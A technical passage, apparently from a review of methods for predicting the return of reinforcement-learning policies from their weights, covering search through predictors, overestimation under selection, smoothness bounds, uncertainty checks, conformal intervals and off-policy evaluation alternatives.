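|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 65 |
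| 100 | 85 | 68 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 82 |

Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return still helps, and the chosen policy gets better as the number of candidates grows. But the overestimate of its return also grows, from 11 points to 23, even though the predictor is right on average.

The search does worse if prediction errors are larger for unfamiliar policies. Suppose 100 familiar policies have a true return of 60 and typical prediction errors of 5, while 100 unfamiliar ones have a true return of 30 and typical errors of 20. The highest prediction will be about 73 among the familiar policies and about 80 among the unfamiliar ones, so the search will usually choose an unfamiliar policy with a true return of 30 instead of a familiar one with a true return of 60.

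Gradients have the same problem, and it gets worse as the number of weights grows. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and the predictor's estimate of each component has an independent error of 0.02. With the 18 parameters of a linear Swimmer policy, the errors have a combined length of only 0.08 and hardly matter. With 5,000 parameters, the combined error has length 1.4 and is mostly at right angles to the true gradient. Moving along the estimated gradient then raises the predicted return by 1.73 per unit of distance, but the true return by only 0.58. This may partly explain why ascent worked so much better for linear policies than for deep ones.

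Faccio and colleagues regularly saw the return of new policies rise to a peak during ascent on the predicted return and then fall. They attribute the fall to the policies entering regions where the predictor had no data. For the digit classifiers, the predictions were quite accurate for about 80 steps, and then performance degraded.

### The offline Swimmer run

The second row of the results table, which comes from the 200-step fragments described earlier, is harder to interpret. The 500 policies that produced the fragments were noisy copies of one random policy. Faccio and colleagues froze the hybrid predictor at several stages of its training and each time trained five new policies through it. Their return was 237 after 7,000 predictor updates and fell to 167 with further updates.

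The ascent can certainly produce policies outside the region covered by the data. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 per weight, and the ascent used the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.02. Adam moves a weight by about 0.02 per step if its gradient keeps the same sign, so 25 steps are enough to move it by one standard deviation of the noise. But new policies could leave the region at every stage, including the one that gave 237, so this alone does not explain why a predictor with more training led to worse policies.

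Overfitting explains the timing better. With 128 steps of experience in each batch, the first 7,000 updates make about nine passes over the data. On later passes, a large predictor can start to fit peculiarities of the 500 policies, and ascent can then lead to policies whose predicted returns are too high.

Temporal-difference learning is another possible cause, since it can make a predictor's errors reinforce one another even while the training loss decreases. Chance may also have contributed, since each stage produced only five policies. Repeating the experiment with several datasets would show how much of the fall was due to chance, and holding out some of the 500 policies would reveal any overfitting. Training another predictor on full returns would remove the effect of temporal-difference learning, but would require complete episodes.

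### Keeping the search under control

The simplest safeguard is to take few ascent steps. Harb and colleagues recommend this, along with periodically checking that the measured return is still rising. Faccio and colleagues suggest using the width of the peak in earlier searches to decide how many steps to take. A learning agent takes only five or ten steps before it runs another episode and updates the predictor, so it already has this safeguard.

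No single number of steps is safe for every task, because the distance the weights move also depends on the step size. Comparing that distance with the spread of the training policies is more useful. In the digit experiment, 80 steps of size 0.001 can move a weight by about 0.08, close to the 0.1 standard deviation of the noise used to produce the training networks. One experiment can't establish a rule, but a reasonable first guess is to start checking with rollouts when the weights have moved about that far.

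Harb and colleagues also recommend starting ascent from several different policies. These searches can run in parallel, and if one gets stuck or leads to a policy whose return the predictor overestimates, another may not. Several starts don't help if the predictor makes the same error everywhere, so choosing the final policy still requires rollouts.

Another safeguard is to restrict the weights themselves, as Bohlinger and Peters did on Ant by clipping them. Moulin and Elbers's modified PPO is also safer than pure ascent, because real rewards still influence every update.

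One can also train the predictor to be pessimistic about the policies that ascent would find. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed a method for design problems in general. During training, it repeatedly takes a design from the data, improves it by 50 ascent steps through the current predictor, and adds a penalty to the loss:

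L = (squared error on the data) + α × (mean prediction after ascent − mean prediction on the data)

If the predictor's mean rating is 90 for the altered designs and 60 for the originals, the penalty is 30α, and training lowers the altered designs' mean relative to the originals'. The final search starts from the best design in the data and also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has made the predictions conservative. The predictor still overrates unfamiliar designs if α is too small, and ascent can't leave the data at all if α is too large, so the method adjusts α automatically to keep the gap between the two means below a chosen limit.

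Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such a predictor does not overestimate the value of designs close to the data. The method gave the best results on four of seven tasks, which included designing proteins, materials and network weights. Its usefulness for policies is less certain.

The usual test for policies is Hopper Controller, a task in *Design-Bench* where the goal is to find a better policy than the 3,200 provided. Each policy has 5,126 weights, so there are too few policies to determine even a linear function of the weights. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, lists Hopper Controller among the standard tasks, along with searches for policies that balance several objectives.

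The scores in the Hopper Controller dataset are also unreliable. *ROMO* (2023) attributes this to a scoring function that was designed for rescaled weights but was given the original ones, so the recorded scores differ from those the same policies get when the function is used correctly. After the researchers relabelled the data, most of the policies still had low scores. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) leaves the task out because of the inconsistency, as did two earlier studies. Published results on Hopper Controller are hard to interpret unless the researchers say which labels they used.

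### Generating a policy for a requested return

Ascent has to start again for every new policy. In *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, Faccio and colleagues instead train a second network, the generator G, which takes a requested return c and outputs all the weights of a policy. They train it through a fingerprint-based predictor V to minimise

(V(G(c)) − c)²

The generator learns to produce policies whose predicted return matches the requested return c. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss doesn't favor raising the prediction beyond c. The generator can still exploit the predictor's errors, because a bad policy with a predicted return of c has the same loss as a good policy with that prediction.

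The policies have two hidden layers of 256 units each, so the matrix between those layers alone has 65,536 weights. The generator builds this matrix from 256 blocks of 16 by 16 weights. One shared network produces every block from the requested return and a learned code of eight numbers specific to that block.

In each training iteration, the agent requests a return from the generator, adds noise to the generated weights, runs the policy for one episode and stores the result. It then updates the predictor and the generator. Requesting a low return teaches the agent little about good policies, while requesting a very high one takes the generator far outside its data. Requesting 20 points more than the best return so far worked slightly better than requesting the best return itself.

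On Swimmer and Hopper, this method learned faster than augmented random search and reached about the same final return. The trained generator could also produce mediocre policies on request, and in these two tasks the measured returns were fairly close to the requested ones. When the task was to balance a pendulum or drive a car up a hill, the measured returns jumped from low to high as the requested return increased. Intermediate returns may be hard or impossible to achieve in such tasks, for example when most of the reward comes from reaching a goal.

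A generator can also learn without a predictor. Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025), in *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, train theirs to reproduce the weights of stored policies, given the returns those policies earned:

(G(c) − θ)²

Two very different policies can have the same return. The loss is then lowest at the average of their weights, which may be a useless policy, like the network of zeros midway between θ and −θ in the earlier tanh example. Di Ventura and colleagues rarely saw this problem in training. They suggest that the generator's initial weights fix one arrangement of hidden units, so the policies it produces and stores remain similar.

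Comparing the generator with and without a predictor gives some idea of how much the predictor contributes. Over 20 runs, the generator reached a return of 300 on Swimmer without a predictor and 320 with one, and both versions reached about 2,070 on Hopper. The version without a predictor took longer to learn to balance a pendulum, and its final returns varied more on that task and on Swimmer. It also sorted its stored policies into groups by return to keep poor ones from dominating the training data, which was crucial for stable training. Because of this additional difference, the comparison can't isolate the predictor's effect.

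## Checking whether a prediction can be trusted

A return predictor outputs a number for any set of weights, including weights unlike any in its training data. Its accuracy on held-out policies is a good guide to its accuracy on a new policy if five conditions hold: the new policy comes from the same population as the training policies, return varies smoothly with the representation, the representation preserves the information that affects return, the environment is unchanged, and nobody selected the policy because its predicted return was high. Smoothness and the representation limit how accurate a predictor can be. The other three conditions determine whether accuracy measured on one set of policies applies to another.

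### The policy comes from the training population

A predictor trained on PPO checkpoints may partly detect how long a network has trained. If it has learned to associate larger weights with higher returns, it may give a high score to a policy from an evolutionary method that starts from large random weights, even though that policy has learned nothing.

The easiest check is to compare how the new policy was trained with how the predictor's training policies were, including the algorithm, its settings, the training time, the network layout and any rescaling of observations. If any of these differ, the held-out accuracy doesn't apply until someone has tested the predictor on a sample of policies like the new one. A match doesn't prove that the accuracy applies, because two runs with the same settings can produce very different policies, so it also helps to measure the new policy's distance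 from the training policies.

### Return varies smoothly with the representation

A predictor scores an unseen policy by relating it to policies it has trained on, which works if similar representations go with similar returns. Tang and colleagues make this precise for two policies, π₁ and π₂, when the predictor trains only on π₁. Let f(π) be the predictor's error on a policy before this training and f̂(π) its error afterwards. Tang and colleagues make three assumptions:

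- Training shrinks the error on π₁ to at most c times its earlier value, where c is below 1.
- After training, the error grows by at most L per unit of distance from π₁. This is a Lipschitz condition, and L is the Lipschitz constant.
- Before training, the error on π₁ was no larger than the error on π₂.

With d for the distance between the policies, applying the second, first and third assumptions in turn gives

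f̂(π₂) ≤ f̂(π₁) + L d ≤ c f(π₁) + L d ≤ c f(π₂) + L d

After training, the error on the second policy, π₂, is therefore at most c times its error before training, plus the Lipschitz constant L times the distance between the two policies. Suppose both errors start at 10, c = 0.2 and L = 50. At a distance of 0.1, the new error on π₂ is at most 2 + 5 = 7. At 0.3, the limit is 2 + 15 = 17, which is higher than the original error. The lemma guarantees an improvement only at distances below 0.8 × 10/50 = 0.16.

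The same argument applies at each step of a training run. If each new policy is 0.1 away from the last, the bound on the error settles at 5/(1 − 0.2) = 6.25. It never reaches zero because every step adds another 5.

The weak point is L, which depends on the true returns as well as the predictor. Tang and colleagues argue that L is finite because the predictor is a network with finite weights and because the values of any two policies differ by a finite amount. The second reason is not enough, since a return that jumps from 0 to 100 at some weight is bounded, but no finite L holds across the jump. L is also hard to estimate, because the errors on pairs of held-out policies give only a lower limit for it and the lemma requires an upper limit.

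### Similar action probabilities, different returns

To see how far apart the returns of two similar policies can be, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the policies differ by at most ε in total variation in every state. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions, so ε = 0.01 means that these probabilities differ by at most one percentage point.

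The derivation starts from a standard identity, which *Model-Free Trajectory-based Policy Optimization with Monotonic Improvement* (2016) uses to limit how much an update can harm a policy:

J(θ′) − J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ))]

The states and actions come from running θ′, while Q and V are the value functions of θ. On average, Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals the reward rₜ plus γV(sₜ₊₁). Each V(sₜ₊₁) cancels with the one in the next term of the sum, which leaves the return of θ′ minus V(s₀). The average of V(s₀) is J(θ).

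The bound now takes three steps:

1. Rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so Q lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).
2. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions of θ. Replacing θ's action probabilities with those of θ′ changes this average by at most ε times the range of Q, or ε/(1 − γ).
3. The identity adds up these differences with weights γᵗ, which sum to 1/(1 − γ).

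Therefore

|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01/0.0001 = 100. Returns lie between 0 and 100, so the bound rules nothing out.

A simple example shows that the problem is not just a loose bound. An agent earns 1 per step until it takes one fatal action, after which it earns nothing. A policy that never takes the fatal action has a return of 100. A second policy takes it with a probability of 1% at each step. It is still alive at step t with probability 0.99ᵗ, so its return is

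1 + 0.99 × 0.99 + (0.99 × 0.99)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50

The two policies agree 99% of the time in every state, yet one earns half as much as the other. The gap is larger without discounting. In a 1,000-step episode, one policy earns 1,000 and the other earns about 100.

This is close to the largest possible difference at these settings. One can pair the random choices of any two such policies so that, while they are in the same state, they choose the same action with a probability of at least 99%. The chance that their rewards at step t differ is then at most 1 − 0.99ᵗ⁺¹, and the discounted sum of these chances limits the difference in return to about 50 points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 point would require an ε of about 0.0001.

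### Small changes to the weights

For deterministic policies with continuous actions, the bound doesn't help even when the actions are close, because any difference in action gives a total variation of 1. It then matters whether the environment amplifies small differences in action. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) analyse this with tools from chaos theory in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*.

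A variant of one of their examples has a single state s between −1 and 1, with a penalty of |s| at each step. The policy is a = 2s + b, and the next state is the action clipped to that range. The agent starts at s = 0. If the bias b is 0, it stays there and the total penalty is 0. If b is 0.001, the state roughly doubles at each step, reaches 1 after ten steps and stays there. With γ = 0.99, the total penalty is then about 91, out of a possible 99.

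The return may have no gradient with respect to the weights if nearby trajectories separate faster than discounting shrinks their effect. With γ = 0.99, a separation that grows by slightly more than 1% per step is enough. If the separation doubles every ten steps, shrinking a weight change by a factor of 1,000 guarantees only that the change in return shrinks by a factor of about 2.7.

Environments with finitely many states, like the two-state example, do not have this problem. The return is also smooth when episodes have limited length and the physics is smooth, but it can still be extremely steep. In the example above, the first ten steps multiply a change in b by about 1,000.

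In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that popular algorithms pass through regions where a single update to a policy's weights can lead to a wide range of returns. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) updated trained PPO policies once on each of many small batches of data and measured the return after each update. They also tested a version of PPO that penalizes heavy-tailed return distributions, in which extreme outcomes are frequent.

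| Task | Standard deviation of returns after one update, PPO | The same, with the penalty | Correlation of PPO critic's values with returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 | 0.50 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 | 0.20 |

A predictor that gave the same estimate for all of a Walker2D policy's neighbours would typically be wrong by at least 799 on this measure, although some of the spread may be chance variation between episodes. The ordinary critic's values tracked the returns poorly there too. With the penalty, the spread fell by 75% at a similar average return. Sensitivity therefore depends on how the policies were trained as well as on the task, and a predictor that is accurate on one population may not be accurate on another.

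Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to imitate an expert on a similar walking task. They moved the weights of a good network by small steps in two directions and ran each network 20 times. Returns varied erratically between neighbouring networks, while the imitation loss, which compares the network's actions with the expert's in states the expert visited, changed almost linearly. A fingerprint also describes a policy by its actions in a fixed set of states, so it could change just as smoothly while the return jumps. Block and colleagues found that taking a moving average of the weights during training removed most of the fluctuation, which suggests that averaged policies might be easier to score.

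The most extreme result comes from *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026), where language models, rather than training, produced the weights of networks that play puzzle games. Each network has about 57,000 parameters. Lehmann added random noise to the weights of 18 of these networks, in proportion to the typical weight size in each array. Without noise, the networks solved 51% of episodes on unseen levels. Noise of one part in 10,000 cut this to 5%, and even one part in 10 million cut it to 31%. Most of the weights are exactly zero, and at the smallest noise level the damage came mainly from disturbing those zeros.

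This is weak evidence about ordinary trained policies, which rarely depend on exact zeros. Some written networks are also less fragile. When Lehmann asked for weights that tolerate noise, the networks from GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of episodes without noise and 59% with noise of one part in 10,000. A weight change of a given size can therefore be harmless in one population of networks but make those in another fail.

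One remedy is to predict a smoother quantity, the policy's average return when Gaussian noise is added to its weights. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this averaging. If returns lie between 0 and 100 and the noise has standard deviation σ per weight, moving the weights by a distance d changes the average by at most about 40d/σ. With σ = 0.05 and d = 0.01, that is 8 points, however sharply the original return varies with the weights. But the prediction then describes the average of many noisy copies, and the original policy may be much better or worse.

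One way to check for smoothness is to run noisy copies of a sample of training policies at several noise levels, with enough episodes per copy to average out chance. If the return is smooth, halving a small amount of noise should roughly halve the spread of the copies' expected returns. If the spread barely shrinks, the predictor is unreliable for individual policies in that region. Wang, Herbert and Gao developed a sampling test based on the same idea.

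### The representation keeps what matters

As noted in the section on learned inputs, policies with the same fingerprint can earn different returns. A single ReLU unit is enough to produce an extreme case.

Take an environment where a point starts at x = 2 and each action a moves it to x + a. The agent earns one point for every step that begins with x between −2.5 and 2.5. The episode ends after 100 steps or when the point leaves this range. Policy A is a = −0.5x, which two ReLU units can compute. Policy B adds a third unit:

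a = −0.5x + 4 ReLU(x − 1.5)

Policy A can also have the third unit, with an outgoing weight of zero, so that both networks have the same layout. The third unit outputs zero at the probing states −1, 0 and 1 because it is active only for states above 1.5.

| Policy | Action at x = −1 | Action at x = 0 | Action at x = 1 | Action at x = 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 100 |
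| B | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Policy A moves from 2 to 1, then to 0.5, and stays in range for the whole episode. Policy B moves from 2 to 3, which ends the episode. A predictor that uses this fingerprint gives both policies the same estimate, so it is wrong by at least 49.5 points on one of them.

Gradient ascent through the predictor cannot repair policy B's third unit, because the unit is inactive at every probing state and the gradient for its weights is therefore zero. Faccio and colleagues consider it an advantage of fingerprints that their gradients exclude weight changes with no effect on the probing actions, but for policy B the excluded weights determine the return.

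With more inputs, one ReLU unit can single out any state outside the region enclosed by the probing states. Tanh units are never exactly inactive, but they can come close enough. If policy B's third unit is replaced with 1 + tanh(20x − 30), the action at x = 2 is still 1, while the action at x = 1 changes by about four billionths. A 32-bit number near 0.5 cannot record a change that small.

Ordinary training may rarely produce such a pair. Episodes start at x = 2, so a learning algorithm would have every reason to remove a unit that ends them at once. The probing states are also learned from the training policies, so they should end up where differences between those policies matter. The Swimmer clone that earned 355 after copying only three actions supports this view. But there are several cases where this reply fails:

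- Training never reached the decisive states. If every training episode starts between −1 and 1, policies A and B earn the same return, and the algorithm has no reason to remove the third unit. The difference appears only when an episode starts at 2.
- Someone has written, edited or merged the weights directly, so reward never shaped the policy's behaviour as a whole.
- Someone wants to mislead the predictor. Anyone who knows the probing states can add a unit that is inactive at all of them.
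- The fingerprints are close but not identical. The networks of Block and colleagues came from ordinary training, and neighbours with nearly the same imitation loss had very different returns.

One can check a prediction by comparing the new policy's actions with those of the training policies that have the most similar fingerprints, using, say, 1,000 observations stored from earlier rollouts. If the actions differ greatly, the fingerprint lacks some information about the policies, although not necessarily information that affects the return. In the example, a single stored observation at x = 2 would separate A from B. If no stored observation comes from the decisive region, this check fails as well.

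### The environment is unchanged

Unless the predictor takes a description of the environment as input, its estimates apply only to the environment in which the training returns were measured. Even a change that keeps the environment's rules the same can reverse the ranking of two policies. In Lehmann's games, the same level can be drawn in different styles. The table compares networks with the same layout on levels that were available during training or writing.

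| Source of the weights | Success in familiar styles | Success in new styles |
|---|---|---|
| trained to imitate a planner | 92% | 13% |
| written by GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 78% |

A predictor trained on success in the familiar styles should rank the first kind of network higher, and it would be badly wrong in the new styles.

The bug in the Ant simulator, which set 84 contact-force readings to zero, could cause a similar failure. The learned probing states also had values near zero for those readings, so the fingerprint contains almost no information about the weights attached to them. If a later version of the simulator reports real contact forces, those weights will start to affect the policy's actions, and policies with nearly the same fingerprint may behave differently.

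Changing only the numerical precision sometimes changes a network's actions. When Lehmann ran 60 of the written networks with a faster, less precise form of arithmetic, 11 chose different actions.

A small reference set of 20 policies with accurately measured returns can be rerun whenever the simulator, the robot or the software changes, which makes changes in return easier to detect. The set should include policies that earn similar returns in different ways. Jabs and colleagues note that policies with the same return can behave very differently, and a new floor surface might harm one gait and leave another unaffected.

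### Nobody selected the policy for its prediction

Choosing policies for their high predicted returns, whether by gradient ascent or from a library, favours those whose returns the predictor overestimates, as explained in the section on search.

Selecting the candidate with the highest predicted return also invalidates error estimates that were correct before the selection. In the earlier example, the true returns of 100 candidates and the predictor's errors both had a standard deviation of 10. An interval of 16.4 points on either side of the prediction contains the true return for 90% of the candidates. But the highest prediction is too high by about 18 points on average, so its interval contains the true return less than half the time.

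When a predictor is used to select policies, its accuracy can be checked on policies selected the same way. For example, one can divide a large collection into batches of 100, run the policy with the highest predicted return in each batch, and compare its actual return with the prediction. The errors on these policies, unlike errors on randomly chosen ones, show how far to trust the prediction for the next policy selected this way.

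### Checks without new rollouts

Three checks require only the predictor, the training policies and the new policy's weights.

**Distance to the training policies.** This test uses the distance from each training policy's representation to the nearest one from a different training run. With 1,000 training policies, a new policy counts as unusual if its distance to the nearest training policy exceeds the 950th smallest of these distances. About 5% of ordinary policies will also fail this test. For raw weights, the hidden units need to be put in a matching order before computing distances.

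*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) detects unfamiliar observations differently, by training one network on familiar data to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The two tend to disagree on unfamiliar data. The same method could take policy representations as input, but whether it would help return predictors is untested. Unfamiliarity suggests that a prediction may be wrong but doesn't prove it, since a predictor may generalise well to some unusual policies. Conversely, policy B has exactly the same fingerprint as policy A, so it passes any distance test based on those three probing states.

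One can measure **disagreement within an ensemble** by training five predictors from different starting weights, each on a different random sample of the training policies. If they predict 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 for a new policy, the data constrain the answer fairly well. If they predict 20, 45, 60, 80 and 95, the average of 60 is unreliable. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a way to get disagreement with less compute, by adding small perturbations to the weights of one trained model instead of training several. It applies this to the actions of robot policies, but one could perturb a return predictor in the same way.

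The binned predictor of Harb and colleagues can't replace an ensemble because its probabilities don't distinguish an erratic policy from a predictor with too little data. If it assigns 50% to returns near 0 and 50% to returns near 100, the policy may be erratic, or the predictor may lack the data to tell whether the policy is good or bad. Harb and colleagues say that choosing new training policies efficiently would require a predictor that represents the uncertainty caused by limited data.

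Ensemble members can also agree and all be wrong. For example, if five predictors all use probing states below 1.5, they receive the same inputs for policies A and B, so none can distinguish them. A check on held-out policies can show whether larger disagreement goes with larger errors, and is worth doing before relying on disagreement.

One check is to reorder the units in each hidden layer, moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights with it. This doesn't change the policy's behaviour, so the prediction shouldn't change either. Suppose four reordered copies get predictions of 40, 55, 70 and 85, which have a standard deviation of 16.8. All four copies have the same true return, so the root-mean-square error of the predictions is at least 16.8, whatever that return is. Calculating this lower limit requires no rollouts.

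The test matters most for predictors that read raw weights, such as those in Faccio and colleagues' 2020 paper. It is also useful for the set encoder, which handles only half of the symmetry. Fingerprints and equivariant networks always pass, so passing is not evidence that they are accurate. A raw-weight predictor trained on noisy copies of one policy may fail because shuffled copies lie outside its training population, but it can still be useful for policies close to the original. For tanh policies, flipping the signs of random units provides a second test of the same kind.

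### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses the predictor's errors on known policies to calculate an interval for a new policy's return. For example, an evaluator could measure the returns of 99 policies that were not used to train the predictor, then calculate the absolute difference between each policy's measured and predicted returns. If the 90th smallest difference is 12 and the prediction for a new policy is 80, the interval runs from 68 to 92.

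This interval has 90% coverage if the new policy and the 99 calibration policies are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 policies is equally likely. The new policy's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Given exchangeability, the coverage holds for any predictor, but a poor one produces wide intervals.

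With n calibration policies and a desired coverage of 1 − α, the error that sets the interval's width is the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when errors are sorted from smallest to largest. Nine policies are enough for 90% coverage if one uses their largest error, but the width then depends heavily on a single policy.

The 90% coverage is an average over policies, so coverage can still be poor for the policies that matter most. If 80% of policies are mediocre and the intervals always cover their returns, but cover the returns of only half of the remaining good ones, overall coverage is still 90%. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration policies, the coverage from a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

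The interval applies to returns measured the same way as the calibration policies' returns. If each calibration return comes from one episode, the interval covers the return of one new episode, which can vary much more than the expected return. If each calibration return is averaged over 100 episodes, the interval is close to an interval for the expected return.

When some policies are easier to score than others, a constant-width interval is wider than necessary for the easy ones. One can instead divide each calibration error by the ensemble's disagreement on that policy, take the 90th smallest ratio, and multiply it by the disagreement on a new policy. If the ratio is 2, a policy with a disagreement of 3 gets an interval of 6 points on either side of its predicted return, and one with a disagreement of 10 gets 20 points. Overall coverage stays at 90% as long as the ensemble was not trained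 on the calibration policies.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption. Ninety-nine checkpoints from one run are not exchangeable with a policy from another run, so the calibration set should contain one randomly chosen policy from each of 99 runs. The next policy in a training run is not exchangeable with its predecessors either, because training keeps changing the population. Policies from a new algorithm and policies picked for their high predicted returns also violate the assumption.

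Some kinds of mismatch between the calibration data and new data can be corrected. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs intervals for returns in ordinary policy evaluation, where the data may come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. It corrects for this difference by drawing samples with unequal probabilities. A similar correction for return predictors would require estimating how much more or less common each kind of policy is in the new population than in the calibration set. This is hard for networks with thousands of weights, and impossible for kinds of policies that the calibration set lacks.

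### Spot rollouts

The remaining check is to run a random sample of the policies, which tests the predictor as a whole. If 10% of its intervals miss the policy's actual return, the chance of finding no miss in a sample of 29 is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. Policies that fail the distance, disagreement or reordering test should also be run, but their results should be recorded separately because they are not a random sample.

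Each policy must be tested over enough episodes to distinguish a wrong prediction from an unlucky episode. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 25 episodes has a standard error of 4, which is accurate enough to test a predicted interval of ±12 points. Detecting rare failures takes far more episodes. A policy that fails badly in one episode out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of showing no such failure in 100 test episodes. It takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

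## When to predict and when to run the policy or use logged data

A trustworthy prediction is only worth having if it takes fewer resources than running the policy. Harb and colleagues used a million episodes for their Swimmer training set, 500 for each of 2,000 policies. The predictor starts to save episodes after 2,000 new policies if measuring each one well enough also takes 500 episodes, or after 50,000 new policies if 20 episodes are enough.

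### The break-even point

The number of new policies at which a predictor pays for itself is

(training policies) × (episodes per training policy) / (episodes per new policy)

If training policies and new policies get the same number of episodes, this is the number of training policies. With 20 episodes per training policy, the Swimmer figure would fall from 50,000 to 2,000.

An estimate from running the policy should count as good enough when it is as accurate as the prediction. Suppose the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 20 and the predictor's typical error is 10. The average of four episodes is just as accurate, since 20/√4 = 10. A predictor trained on a million episodes therefore saves episodes overall only after it has been used on 250,000 policies.

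A group that has already trained hundreds of agents and saved their weights and returns needs no new episodes for the training set, but it still has to test the predictor. Measuring 100 held-out policies over 25 episodes each takes 2,500 episodes. If predicting a new policy's return saves 20 episodes, the group recovers those 2,500 after 125 new policies. The saved returns must also match the saved policies. Agents often explore at random during training, so a return recorded then may be lower than the same weights would earn without exploration.

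On physical robots, logged data may be the only option because running the policy takes so much human time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the robot model OpenVLA in which 2,500 rollouts took 100 human hours. At that rate, a million rollouts would take 40,000 human hours.

### What the alternatives need

| Method | What it needs | Work for each new policy | Typical failure |
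|---|---|---|---|
| return predictor | many measured policies | one prediction | the policy is unlike the training policies |
| rollouts | access to the environment | many episodes | too few episodes, or a harmful trial |
| importance sampling | logged episodes with action probabilities | reweighting the log | a few episodes dominate the estimate |
| fitted Q evaluation | logged steps | training a value function | the log lacks the policy's actions |
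| learned simulator | logged steps, often as video | simulated episodes | errors build up, or the simulator shows false successes |
| model checking | a complete model of the environment | one calculation | the model is wrong or too large |

### Reweighting logged episodes

Importance sampling estimates a new policy's return from episodes logged under an old policy, giving more weight to episodes that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old one was. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B. The old policy chose each action half the time, while the new policy chooses A with probability 0.9. The new policy is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to take each logged A, and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely to take each logged B. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios for its two steps.

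| Logged actions | Return | Weight | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | 3.24 | 6.48 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| B, A | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| B, B | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

If the log contains each kind of episode equally often, the average logged return is 1 and the weighted average is 7.2/4 = 1.8, which equals the new policy's expected return. But 90% of that estimate comes from one kind of episode, so a small log with few episodes of that kind gives a badly wrong estimate.

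Longer episodes make this much worse. In the example, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.64 per step. Dividing the number of logged episodes by the average squared weight for a full episode gives roughly the number of ordinary episodes that would be as informative as the log. For 10,000 logged episodes, that number is about 71 if each has 10 steps and less than one if each has 20. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this "curse of horizon" and concludes that the method suits only policies very close to the one that produced the data. In the extreme case of a deterministic new policy, if the logged policy chose between two actions at random, only about one 20-step episode in a million matches the new policy's choices throughout.

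A common improvement weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. In the two-step example, this cuts the standard deviation of a one-episode estimate from 2.7 to 2.0. It is not enough for simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, where *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports estimates that vanish or vary enormously, even though 90% of the logged actions came from the policy being evaluated.

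Weighting states instead of whole episodes helps more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests this in a small simulation of a family-support programme. The variance of the state weights rose from 0.13 for 4-step episodes to 6.28 for 64-step episodes, while the variance of whole-episode weights grew geometrically.

### Fitting values to logged steps

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids importance weights by working backwards from the last step. In the two-step example, A is worth 1 at the second step and B is worth 0, so the second step is worth 0.9 on average under the new policy. Counting the 0.9 expected from the second step, A is worth 1.9 at the first step and B is worth 0.9. The new policy's expected return is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. This calculation needs only one logged example of each action at each step.

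In larger tasks, a network learns these values from logged steps, using the action that the new policy would take in each next state. If that action isn't in the log, the network has to extrapolate its value, and any error spreads to the values of earlier states. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) describes FQE as performing strongly on benchmarks with continuous actions. FQE's main disadvantage compared with a return predictor is that it has to train a separate value function for each new policy.

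Some researchers report several estimates of the same policy's return. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four: one from simulated episodes in a learned model, one from FQE, one from importance sampling, and a "doubly robust" estimate that combines the last two. Agreement among them is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because all four depend on the same log.

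### Learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The policy acts on the predicted observation, the simulator predicts the next one, and so on. In robotics, the observations are usually video from several cameras, and a person or another model judges whether the robot succeeded. The approach works for robot policies far larger than those whose returns have been predicted from their weights.

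*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared simulated results for eight policies with more than 1,600 real trials. On familiar tasks, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. Simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and new objects sometimes appeared when the gripper touched something.

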